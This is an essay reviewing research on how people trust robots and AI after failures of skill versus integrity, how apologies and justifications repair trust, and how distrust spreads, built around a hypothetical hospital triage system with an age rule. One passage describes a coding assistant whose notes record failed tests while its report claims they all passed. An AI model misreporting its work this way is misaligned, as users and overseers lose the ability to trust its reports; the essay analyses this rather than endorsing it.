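|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

A robot that picks red circles looks incompetent and one that picks pink triangles looks selfish, though either choice loses the team 100 points. After each round, before seeing what the robot found, the player decides whether to add the robot's points to the team's total. This decision provides a behavioural measure of trust in addition to what players say.

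The 2021 paper describes only the design. In 2024 the group published results from 100 participants in a collaborative search task. The moral violation damaged trust more than a performance violation of the same size. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) reports another online experiment, in which a robot repeatedly let its partner down. Moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did.

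Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), found much less difference. Forty-four people played a game with real money in which they lent up to $13 a round to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO. The partner ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money and then decided how much to send back. In the third and fourth rounds, it did one of three things:

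- ran into buildings and searched areas with no boxes (an ability violation);
- mostly collected red boxes, which paid only the runner (a benevolence violation);
- sent back less than it had promised for no apparent reason (an integrity violation).

The partner sent back the same amount in all three cases. Ratings of its ability fell more when it ran badly than after the other violations. The type of violation made no other significant difference to ratings or to people's lending. Ratings of benevolence and integrity fell about as far when the partner ran badly as when it broke its promise.

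Alarcon and colleagues split 44 people across six conditions, about seven in each, and call their study underpowered. The game may also have blurred the distinction it was testing. Lenders could see how many boxes the partner had collected but not how much money it had made, so they might have read a small repayment as either a poor round or a broken promise. Alarcon and colleagues also think people may have been confused because a robot has no use for money. The null result therefore gives little reason to doubt the experiments in which moral violations hurt trust more.

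The game did hint at a difference between humans and robots, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. People rated the human's integrity lower than the robot's when the partner broke its promise, and the robot's lower when the partner ran badly. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of emotions, found something similar. Ability violations reduced people's positive feelings more when a robot committed them, while integrity and benevolence violations did so more when a human committed them. Perhaps people don't think of a robot as able to betray them, but they could still stop trusting and relying on it without feeling hurt.

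### Judging people by intentions and machines by outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian et al., 2021), the largest comparison of how people judge humans and machines, studied moral judgement rather than trust. In it, 5,904 people in the United States read short stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing, and answered questions about how harmful, intentional and wrong the act was. The book's summary is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

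Behind the slogan is a statistical model of how wrong an act seems. In simplified form:

wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × (harm × intention)

For machines, harm on its own tended to be the best predictor of wrongness. For humans the best predictor was harm multiplied by intention, so a harmful act seemed very wrong only if it also seemed deliberate. To see what this does, suppose that an act scores 0.8 for harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and use these invented weights:

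- person: 0.1 × harm + 0.8 × (harm × intention)
- machine: 0.6 × harm + 0.1 × (harm × intention)

| | Wrongness if a person did it | Wrongness if a machine did it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident (intention 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Deliberate act (intention 0.9) | 0.66 | 0.55 |

People excuse a person's accident but not a machine's, and they condemn a deliberate act more when a person commits it. Hidalgo and colleagues found that participants judged machines more harshly than people in most situations, including car accidents, but less harshly when harm and intention were both high. Participants also tended to see either a lot of intention or very little in what a person did, while their ratings for machines clustered around a single level.

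If the triage system follows this pattern, people will see less difference in how wrong it is for the system to misread the scan and to apply the age rule than they would if a doctor did the same things. A doctor who misread the scan might get sympathy that the system won't.

In the simulated missions, the partner's account mattered about as much when the partner was a robot as when it was human. Hidalgo and colleagues' principle seems to predict that a robot's account should not matter, because the explosion was the same either way. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the two projects measured different judgments. Hidalgo and colleagues asked how wrong an act was, which may depend mostly on its outcome. The students in the missions rated whether their partner would act in their best interest, which concerns the next mission. A student who has just learned that the robot puts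 speed first has good reason to lower that rating without blaming the robot. Hidalgo and colleagues also call their principle a simplification, and one of the findings behind it did not clearly replicate. An earlier study had found that people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train to kill one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the study with 200 people, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

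In *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo explore the idea that people picture a different kind of mind in a machine than in a person. If so, people would judge more human-like machines more as they judge other people.

### Whether seeing a mind helps repair

The kind of mind people see in a robot may also affect how well it can regain their trust. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk inspect boxes picked by a simulated warehouse robot. After a short training session, participants rated how capable the robot was of feeling things (conscious experience) and of planning and acting on goals (intentional agency). For most of them, the robot then picked the wrong box three times out of ten. After each mistake, it apologised, denied the error, promised to do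 better or stayed silent, depending on the group.

An apology worked better the more feeling, or "experience", people saw in the robot. With each extra point on the experience scale, the change in trust after an apology was 0.44 points more favourable. The figure was 0.32 for denials, about zero for promises and 0.15 for silence. Esterwood and Robert conclude that perceived experience helps both apologies and denials, probably because people find the robot more sincere. The evidence is better for apologies, because their advantage over silence grew significantly with perceived experience, while the corresponding result for denials could easily be chance.

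Perceived agency made no significant difference to how well any of the replies worked. But every failure in the experiment was a wrong box, and nobody had reason to think that the robot had chosen it deliberately, so people may still care whether a robot acts on purpose. Agency should matter most when a robot knowingly does something that people object to, which this experiment didn't test. The experiment also didn't manipulate how much mind people saw in the robot, so people who see feelings in robots may just be more receptive to apologies in general.

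### Cases that are hard to sort

Researchers decide in advance which failures count as failures of integrity, but people may classify a machine's failures differently. Zhang (2021), in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, analysed 743 observations from an online experiment on robots' technical failures and found that people distinguished competence from integrity less clearly than research on humans would suggest.

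A failure is a competence failure if more skill, better information or working equipment would have prevented it. If not, the next question is where the objectionable priority came from.

When a developer chose the objective, the integrity failure is the developer's. Kox and colleagues give the example of security robots that patrol car parks to prevent break-ins. Sharper cameras will not reassure someone who thinks the robots invade people's privacy, because that person objects to what their makers designed them to do. The triage system's age rule is the same kind of case if the hospital or its supplier wrote it. The son may blame the people who chose the rule, but he also has reason to distrust the system as long as it applies the rule.

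An AI model that misreports its own work can come closer to an integrity failure of the system itself. Suppose a coding assistant tells its user that all the tests passed when two failed. If it misread the test log, it made a mistake. But if its working notes record the two failures and its report omits them, it read the log correctly and still gave a false report. The developers may not have intended this either, since they train such models instead of writing out every rule, and a model can pick up habits that nobody chose. "Dishonest" is then a fair description of the assistant's behavior, even for someone who doubts that it has intentions. The developers may still share the fault, for instance if their training rewarded reports of success without checking them.

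When an assistant wrongly reports success, users usually can't see whether it made an honest mistake or hid a failure, but a run of errors gives some indication. An assistant that is bad at reading logs should sometimes report failures that didn't happen, while one that has learned to look successful will err mostly in its own favour. After an honest mistake, the assistant's earlier reports are still fairly good evidence of its skill. If it has been hiding failures, those reports lose much of their value as evidence, and the user has to doubt its competence as well as its honesty.

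Bias from training data is the hardest case to classify as a failure of skill or of integrity. Some of it is plainly a lack of skill. Hidalgo and colleagues describe facial recognition systems that are less accurate on darker faces, especially those of black women, and better data can reduce such errors. Selling such a system is an integrity failure if the company knew about the problem. If the company never checked, some people will see carelessness and others indifference to the people it harmed.

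Participants in the book's experiments could condemn a biased system without first deciding whether it had integrity. In one story, either a hiring manager or an algorithm never selected candidates from a particular ethnic group, even when they were equally qualified. People saw more intention in the manager and held the manager more responsible. But they judged the manager's conduct only slightly worse than the algorithm's, apparently because the discrimination was bad enough regardless of intent.

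Better data can't remove every complaint of bias, because people disagree about what a fair result would be. Hidalgo and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 100 loan applicants. Suppose that 40 people in group A and 20 in group B would repay a loan, and that the bank's system correctly predicts who they are. If the bank lends to 20 people in each group, both groups get the same share of loans, but 20 people in group A who would have repaid are turned away. If it lends to everyone who would repay, group A gets twice as many loans. People who want the groups to get equal shares will see the second policy as biased, and people who want every reliable borrower to get a loan will see the first as unjust.

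## How far trust falls, how long the loss lasts and how it spreads

People who think the bank's loan policy or the hospital's age rule is unjust may say their trust has collapsed, but that can mean several things. The woman's son might trust the triage system much less on the day he learns about the rule. He might still distrust it a year later. He might take his own children to another hospital, or start to doubt AI systems that had nothing to do with his mother's case. Any of these could happen without the others. He might be furious for a month and then get over it, or be only mildly disappointed but never go back.

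### Losses that partly recover

In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) tracked trust in an AI teammate that acted ethically or unethically during three simulated missions. Each team had two human members and an AI played by a confederate of the researchers. After each mission, participants reported their trust in the AI, including how closely they wanted to monitor it, how confident they were in it and how much they feared it. Unethical acts affected nearly all of these measures, but by the third mission trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level.

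This is weaker evidence of recovery than it sounds. Participants gave their first ratings after the first mission, when the AI had already acted once, so trust in an unethical AI may already have been low. A return to that level means that people regained the trust they had lost since then, but they may still have trusted the AI less than they would have trusted a well-behaved one.

Even a partial recovery is a little surprising if people treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character. One possible explanation is that confidence and monitoring depend partly on whether a teammate gets the job done, which an unethical teammate can still do. Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming*. They held focus groups with people who had just worked with a simulated AI teammate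 that committed ethical violations. Participants thought worse of it and trusted it less, and its apologies and denials didn't help, but they said they could still trust it to perform tasks.

Textor and colleagues also had people read scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that followed or broke various ethical principles. Breaking a principle lowered both trust and ratings of how ethical the AI was. Which principle it broke affected the ethical ratings but not trust. People may lose trust mainly because they learn that the AI will break principles at all, which is reason enough to monitor it. The trust scale may also have been too insensitive to detect smaller differences, as the overlapping scales in Ullman and Malle's study were. In either case, people's judgments of how wrong a decision was are a poor guide to how much trust they will lose.

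The loss of trust can also depend on how mature people think the machine is. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about working with autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, so they might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they thought it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it after the same act. They would then want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could, and they would expect some sign that it was improving.

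The pilots were predicting their own reactions, which people often get wrong. The idea is still plausible, because an immature system's failure is weaker evidence of what it will do later. But it would not help the hospital much, because the son had no part in developing the triage system, whereas a pilot who trains a machine can correct it. The hospital also presumably told patients that the system was ready.

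### Repeated failures

Esterwood ran a series of experiments on repeated failures by a robot. A simulated warehouse robot picked boxes for a person to check, and each wrong pick lost the pair time and a chance to score. After three wrong picks, none of the four replies Esterwood tested (apology, denial, explanation and promise) had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denial worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well.

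University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023), a press release about the experiment, reports 240 participants and quotes Esterwood's co-author Lionel Robert as saying the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". The experiment doesn't really show that the third failure is decisive. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only at the end, so full repair might already have been impossible after one mistake. Another experiment in the series measured trust after each mistake and found that the replies made a significant difference only after the second. If each failure simply reduced people's patience, replies should have worked best after the first.

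People also have good reason not to trust this robot fully again. It picked three wrong boxes in a task of ten, and an apology doesn't change that. A reply that fully restored its ability rating would have led people to overrate it.

Integrity ratings didn't fully recover after any of the robot's replies, which is harder to explain because every failure was a mistake. A robot that promises to do better and then picks another wrong box has arguably broken its word, and repeated apologies may start to look insincere. But explanations commit the robot to nothing, and the ratings didn't fully recover after those either. People may let a poor record affect all their ratings.

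The experiments don't cover a system that repeatedly does something people think is morally wrong. In the warehouse, people learned a little more from each mistake about how often the robot fails. The son would learn much less if the triage system ranked a second patient by age, because he already knows that it applies the rule to everyone.

### Spread to other systems

A failure can lower trust in systems that had no part in it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this with 3,724 people, mostly about government benefits. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and others read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations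 for Kentucky, and the second group rated another person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

The result held in a representative US sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. People who did better on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much. Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another because they see algorithms as more alike. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 and that of people at 4.46. When participants read that the states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common, the rating for another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64 and no longer differed significantly from the rating for another person.

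One problem is that the last test all but told participants not to generalise. A more serious one is that everyone in the main experiments read about a failure. Without a group that didn't, the results can't show how much of the error people expected was due to the story and how much they would have expected from any algorithm anyway. The drop to 4.64 suggests that generalising explains at least part of that expectation.

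*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) has the missing comparison. Participants read about an office assistant that was either human or AI. Some read that the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work. The download disrupted its colleagues' work and got many employees scolded. Others read that the assistant downloaded ordinary software in the approved way. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to act immorally. The table gives the ratings for others of its kind, on a scale from 1 to 7.

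| Group that participants rated | After the ordinary act | After the malicious act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The top two rows come from an experiment with 720 people, in which a bad chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbots about as much as a bad human assistant damaged that of human assistants (the difference wasn't significant). The bottom two come from an experiment with 684 people, in which the assistant had a name, Ezal, and people judged much broader groups. One AI's act lowered their opinion of AIs in general, while one person's act barely changed their opinion of humanity.

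Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and say that people judged AIs more harshly, but only the change in the ratings supports that. Even after reading about the malicious AI, people thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general. Differences in experience could also explain the larger change without a double standard. Everyone has met a great many people, so they learn almost nothing new about humanity from one more dishonest assistant. Most participants had much less experience of AI, and a single case should change an opinion more when that opinion rests on little evidence. Manoli and colleagues also mention this lack of experience, but they put more weight on the idea that people see AIs as all alike.

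Whether generalising is a mistake depends on what the systems share. Longoni and colleagues point out that US agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build them in-house, so an error in Arkansas's system is weak evidence about Kentucky's. But if two hospitals bought the same triage system, the son would be right to distrust it in both. The same applies to two chatbots built on one model.

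Doubt can also spread from one task to another within the same system. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a summary of lab experiments in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. When an AI failed at something easy for a person, they concluded too readily that it was bad at other tasks. Those were failures of skill, whereas someone who objects to the age rule has a better reason to wonder what other rules the system follows, because whoever approved one objectionable priority may have approved more.

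When an AI acts unethically, trust in the people around it seems to suffer less than trust in the AI. In the three-mission study by Schelble and colleagues, the AI's ethical behavior was mostly unrelated to participants' trust in their human teammate. But *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a study of forty teams, found lower trust in the team as a whole when its AI member acted unethically.

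### Staying away

People who stop using a system can't see it improve. The players in Webb and colleagues' firefighting game who regained trust by playing on could not have done so if they had left. Esterwood makes a similar point about warehouse robots, which may never get the chance to do better after a mistake. Robert adds that workers might bypass a robot they no longer trust, and that this could hurt their own performance and even get them fired. (People can also retaliate, a reaction that Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I don't believe you*, examined with a robot that broke a promise in a competitive game.)

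People usually can't choose whether an algorithm or a person handles their case at a public service, but they can choose not to apply. Longoni and colleagues therefore asked people how likely they would be to apply for three services after reading that an algorithm or a person had made errors in a similar service elsewhere. Scores run from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more reluctance. The last column gives the share of the difference that the statistical analysis attributed to people expecting more errors from the algorithm.

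| Service | After a person's errors | After an algorithm's errors | Share due to expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 2.63 | 3.15 | 25% |
| Cash aid for families | 2.93 | 3.97 | 30% |
| Consumer protection | 3.56 | 4.36 | 24% |

So at least 70% of the extra reluctance came from something other than expected errors. Many participants may not have wanted an algorithm to decide their case, whatever its record. If so, proof that a new system makes fewer mistakes would regain the trust of only some of them. Adding a person might do more. In a separate experiment, participants expected fewer errors from an algorithm that only made a first calculation for a human official (4.30) than from one that decided alone (5.39). Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight stops the failure from spreading, but the official made the final decision, so participants may just have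 been rating the official.

People also give nothing up by saying on a questionnaire that they would avoid a service. Someone who needs disability benefits would lose a great deal by turning them down, so many who say they would stay away might apply anyway. Use of a service could therefore stay steady while trust in it is low, much as the students in Kox and colleagues' missions were still willing to take along a partner they had come to like less.

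### Weaker outrage

People generalise readily from an algorithm's failures, but in one study they were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a human was. For *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 people about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because its screener gave women's applications lower ratings. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the screener was a human resources specialist and 61 when it was an algorithm. People saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings (59 against 75), and that accounted statistically for the whole difference in outrage.

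Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference in their first 240 participants, and announced a plan to recruit more before doing so. Five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination found the same pattern, though it was weakest in the largest, with about 1,500 people in the UK. The average of 61 also shows that people weren't indifferent. When the researchers asked about the company instead of the discrimination, people who hadn't yet heard of any harm were angrier at one that let an algorithm screen applicants. News of the discrimination then raised their anger less than it did when a person was responsible.

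Findings about motives conflict. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 people saw more sexism behind an algorithm's discrimination than behind the same act by a person. Bigman also worked on the conflicting research, so a difference between rival labs is unlikely to explain the disagreement. How much prejudice people see in an algorithm probably depends on details of the story that researchers haven't yet identified.

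Even if people are less outraged at algorithms than at people, they could distrust them for longer. When a person does wrong, outrage and distrust usually go together, because a manager who dislikes women will probably discriminate again, while one who made an honest mistake will probably take more care. An algorithm's lack of malice doesn't offer the same reassurance, because an algorithm that gives women lower ratings will keep doing so until someone changes it.

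In a study by Longoni and colleagues, people read about a failure in one police department's attempts to prevent child abuse, then rated their trust in another department. They gave it 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm for the job and 4.02 if it used a person. But Longoni and colleagues didn't measure outrage, and Bigman and colleagues didn't measure trust, so the combination is still only a reasonable guess. Whether the distrust would last is even less certain, because participants in both projects answered soon after reading a short story. Manoli and colleagues suggest testing people again weeks or months later.

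The errors in Longoni and colleagues' experiments were also clear-cut, such as false accusations of fraud, so the experiments don't show what happens when people disagree about whether a decision was wrong. The son might persuade few others that the age rule should count against AI in general, because many would think the rule is fair.

Weak outrage could make distrust last. Outrage moves people to punish wrongdoers and to act together. Bigman and colleagues found that men judging a lawsuit held the company less liable for intentional discrimination when an algorithm had done the screening (49 out of 100, compared with 67 when a person had done it). If fewer people complain or sue, a company has less reason to fix its algorithm, and applicants have good reason to distrust it as long as the fault remains.

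## Decisions on which people disagree, and the attempt to justify them

Hardly anyone who read about Renergi's bribes or the accountant's fraud would have defended them, but many people think a hospital should put younger patients first. Those who do have no reason to trust the triage system less for following the age rule, and some may trust it more.

### Why people object

People can object to a decision for different reasons, and the reason affects what might win back their trust. Suppose the system gives the last bed to someone else and the woman's son finds out why. There are at least three possibilities:

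- The other patient is the hospital director's brother. Favouring him breaks a norm that nearly everyone shares.
- The other patient is 30 years younger. The hospital has put years of life ahead of equal treatment for the old, and people divide over which of these values should come first.
- The system predicted that the woman would die even in intensive care. Her son agrees that beds should go to patients they can save, but he thinks the prediction is wrong. Whether the decision was wrong depends on a disputed fact.

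If the system favoured the director's brother, the hospital cannot justify the decision, and trying to would suggest that it didn't see the problem. If the son disputes the prediction, figures on how similar patients fared might persuade him or prove him right. But figures can't show whether years of life should count for more than equal treatment.

Many disputes mix facts with values. Some people may support the age rule because they believe younger patients are more likely to survive intensive care. They might drop it if healthy 70-year-olds turned out to do just as well, but people who support it because younger patients have more years left to live would not. Asking someone whether they would change their mind if the facts were different can show what they object to. If the son would still object, survival statistics don't address his objection.

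### One decision, two audiences

People see integrity only in principles they accept, so news of the age rule should lower trust among those who reject the rule and may raise trust among those who accept it. The scores below, out of 100, are invented and describe 100 relatives of patients, 60 of whom accept the rule.

| | 60 who accept the rule | 40 who reject it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they learn about the rule | 70 | 70 | 70 |
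| After they learn about it | 80 | 40 | 64 |
| If the hospital then apologises and drops the rule | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| If the hospital justifies the rule instead | 80 | 50 | 68 |

Average trust falls when the relatives learn about the rule, although most of them now trust the system more. The apology wins back many critics but loses more trust among supporters, who have just heard the hospital call their principle a mistake. The hospital would think the apology had worked well if it surveyed only the people who complained, and that it had backfired if it looked only at the average.

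It is uncertain whether real supporters would react this way. The experiments with the accountant and Renergi couldn't test this, because fraud and bribery have hardly any supporters to alienate. An apology might also avoid the problem if it covers something both sides think is wrong. The hospital could apologise for not telling patients about the rule while defending the rule. The son might accept that apology, but it wouldn't answer his main complaint.

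### Distrust of utilitarian advice

Psychologists often study moral disagreement with trolley problems, in which one person's death would save several others. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, so they generally favour the sacrifice. Others hold that killing is wrong even when it saves more lives. People's answers also depend on how the person dies. They are more willing to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person than to push a man off a footbridge to stop it.

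*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments on such dilemmas with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first experiment, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas. In one, the death was a means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers wouldn't find the people hiding with it. In the other, the death was a side effect, such as redirecting poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Participants said what they thought was right, read an adviser's recommendation and rated how trustworthy the adviser was. Some read about human advisers and the rest about AI advisers that gave the same advice.

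About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, but only 42% did when it was a means. Participants also trusted advisers who recommended the sacrifice more in the side-effect dilemmas and less in the others.

Much of this came from agreement with the advice. The standardised coefficient linking trust to agreement was .48 in the side-effect dilemmas and .58 in the others. Whether the adviser was human or AI mattered less (.32 and .14). After Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, people still trusted advisers who opposed the sacrifice slightly more in both kinds of dilemma. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust also depends on "whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning the AI uses". That is true, but agreement with the conclusion mattered more in this experiment.

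People trusted AI advisers less than human advisers overall, but utilitarian advice didn't clearly reduce trust in an AI more than it reduced trust in a human. In the second experiment, with 1,030 people, Myers and Everett found that distrust of advisers who recommended killing one person to save others was stronger when the adviser was human, after accounting for agreement with the advice.

The second experiment also tested advice to help strangers at the expense of people closer to home. In one dilemma, an engineer could spend a week building houses for charity or a week with her lonely, housebound mother. Only 22% of participants favoured the greater good in such dilemmas, and participants had less trust in advisers who recommended it. But this distrust disappeared when Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. People seem to distrust advisers who recommend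 charity over family only because they disagree with the advice, whereas recommending a killing also seems to count against an adviser's character.

The age rule doesn't use the woman's death to save anyone, so it is closer to the side-effect dilemmas and should cause less distrust than smothering a baby. The hospital's role may also reduce distrust, because a triage system is more like a public official than a friend. Myers and Everett cite research in which people thought that someone who put the greater good ahead of those close to them would make a worse friend but a better political leader.

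In triage, someone always goes without a bed, so nobody can avoid responsibility by doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people, on rescue dilemmas with the same constraint. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it, so they don't always want a robot to save the most lives. A triage system that counts only survival and years of life might offend people who think it should matter whether patients are to blame for needing care.

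### What people expect of a moral machine

People expect AI to be utilitarian, even though they often distrust it for that. In two online experiments with 316 people, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, 2015) found that participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for several. Participants also blamed robots less than humans for doing so, though Hidalgo and colleagues couldn't clearly replicate a result of this kind. In Myers and Everett's second experiment, people found utilitarian advice less surprising from an AI than from a human, and they generally trusted advisers more when the advice didn't surprise them.

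Actual chatbots may not fit the expectation. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas. If people blame machines more for failing to act, as the 2015 experiments suggest, favouring inaction won't protect a chatbot from blame.

People who agreed with an AI adviser were also more likely to expect to disagree with it next time than people who agreed with a human adviser. So even relatives who approve of the age rule may not expect to approve of the system's next decision.

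An adviser who sticks to a principle gets some credit from people who reject it. In Myers and Everett's last experiment, 377 people read about James, whom a man with explosives tells to kill a random colleague or let five others die. They then read two variations. One replaced James with a woman, Julie, and the other raised the number of people at risk to about 1,000. Four advisers responded differently:

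| Adviser | Five others at risk | Julie instead of James | About 1,000 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always for the killing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always against it | No | No | No |
| Responds to the number of lives | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

People most trusted the adviser who always opposed the killing, and least trusted the one who changed the advice for Julie. They disagreed most with the adviser who always recommended killing, yet trusted that adviser more than the erratic one. Myers and Everett conclude that people prefer consistent advisers even to those who change their advice for good reasons. The ratings don't fully support this, because people didn't trust the adviser who always recommended killing significantly more or less than the one who responded to the number of lives.

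Applying the age rule without exception might therefore preserve a little trust among its critics. If the hospital quietly waived the rule for well-connected patients, it would probably lose trust among both critics and supporters.

How a chatbot talks can also affect how people take its moral advice. PsyPost describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*. They had 447 people in China, mostly young and urban, chat with a custom-built bot about stress for about six minutes. The bot was warm and used emojis with some participants, and was formal and efficient with others. Participants then read a moral dilemma, with or without a risk of death, and got a scripted answer that either accepted harm to prevent greater harm or refused on the ground that causing harm is wrong.

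Participants saw slightly more moral emotion, such as concern for others, in the bot when it accepted harm to one person to save more people. This is compatible with Myers and Everett's results, because people can think an adviser cares and still not trust its advice. The bot's style made little difference on its own. People tended to trust the warm bot more when the stakes were low, but when lives were at stake, they saw more moral agency and emotion in the formal bot, especially if it recommended the trade-off. Zhang concluded that an AI's manner should fit the situation and that more empathy isn't always better. This gives the hospital a reason to explain the decision carefully to the son before trying to sound sympathetic.

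### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes what caused a decision, while a justification appeals to a norm or value to argue that the decision was right. "The system ranked your mother lower because she is 70" is an explanation. "Everyone should have a fair chance to live a full life, and the younger man has had less of his" is a justification. The woman's son could accept the explanation as true and still reject the justification.

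A decision can also have a good justification that played no part in causing it. The developers might have copied the age rule from another hospital's software without thinking about it. The fair-chance argument would then not explain the rule, but it could still be a good argument for it. *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes motivating reasons, which led to an act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it. According to the paper, a justification needs only normative reasons, so people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain how it works.

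That seems too generous for trust in future decisions. If the system's past rankings fit the fair-chance argument only by accident, its next ranking may not fit. The argument is more reliable when the hospital can show that the system follows a particular rule and then justify that rule.

The best evidence that justifications repair trust comes from *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, which reports three experiments with 3,596 people. The robots in these experiments had to break one norm to follow another. Justifications, which named the norms and values that the robot's action upheld, did more than mere explanations to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who disagreed with what the robot did. The researchers concluded that people blamed the robot for the particular act but still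 thought it was generally able to make trustworthy decisions.

This makes sense if a justification rules out worse motives. The son might suspect that the hospital prefers patients with better insurance. If he believes the fair-chance justification, he has less reason to suspect this, so his trust can rise even though he still thinks the age rule is wrong.

However, justifications don't cancel the effect of disagreement. In Myers and Everett's first two experiments, every adviser gave a justification, such as "killing people is just wrong", and agreement still strongly predicted trust. The experiments can't show how much the justifications helped, because they included no advisers without one.

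The question researchers ask also matters. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) compared three kinds of answer from a robot accounting for its behaviour in a shop. People rated their trust in its ability "to obey norms in a principled way". The type of answer affected trust overall (p = .005), though one of the key comparisons narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Someone could agree that a robot obeys norms in a principled way and still think it has the wrong norms, as the son might think of the triage system.

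A reason also has to be believable coming from whoever gives it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, found that people accepted eating cookies with friends as a reason for an offer when a human gave it, but thought it implausible from a robot. They suspected more hidden costs in the robot's offer, trusted the robot less and were less likely to accept. People might respond similarly to a triage system that claimed to have agonised over the woman's case.

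### Why a reason can make things worse

In Kox and colleagues' military missions, a partner also gave a reason for a deliberate choice, and students then saw the partner as less benevolent than before. Several differences between the studies could explain why this result appears to conflict with the experiments in which justifications restored trust.

The partner in the missions gave speed as its reason. This was a legitimate aim, because Kox and colleagues had told students to search the area "as thoroughly and quickly as possible". But the partner never said why saving time was worth the danger, and most people would put a teammate's safety ahead of saving a few minutes. Its account falls somewhere between an explanation and a justification.

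The students were rating a partner that had endangered them, whereas people who only watch a robot choose between norms can be more detached. Kox and colleagues suggest that the students had assumed their partner would put their safety first, so its account may have felt like a broken promise even though it had not made one.

The missions also differed in what they measured, which included ratings of the robot partner's benevolence and ability. An honest justification could not have raised the benevolence rating much, because the partner had just admitted putting the student's safety second. Its ability rating rose, which is compatible with the idea that people can object to what a robot did and still think it capable of making decisions.

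People's beliefs beforehand also differed. Right after the explosion, ratings of ability fell about twice as far as the other ratings, so many students probably thought the partner had made a mistake. The account then replaced that innocent cause with an objectionable one. If people already know that a robot acted deliberately, a justification can only improve on what they might otherwise suspect.

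The quality of the reason may matter more than who was harmed. The robot in Webb and colleagues' firefighting game also let down the person rating it, but its integrity ratings rose because it did so to help someone evacuate. This is weak evidence, because the game was small and players lost little from the refusal.

The son's position is more like the students'. A justification of the age rule will probably do less to restore his trust than that of relatives who read about it in the newspaper. It may also convince him that the hospital has principles but not that it cared about his mother.

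Admitting that a decision was hard might help. Myers and Everett cite an experiment in which people distrusted someone less for making a utilitarian choice if that person said it had been very difficult. The partner in the missions gave no sign that the choice had been hard. A claim to have struggled may not be plausible from an AI, but the hospital's staff could truthfully say that they struggled to choose the rule.

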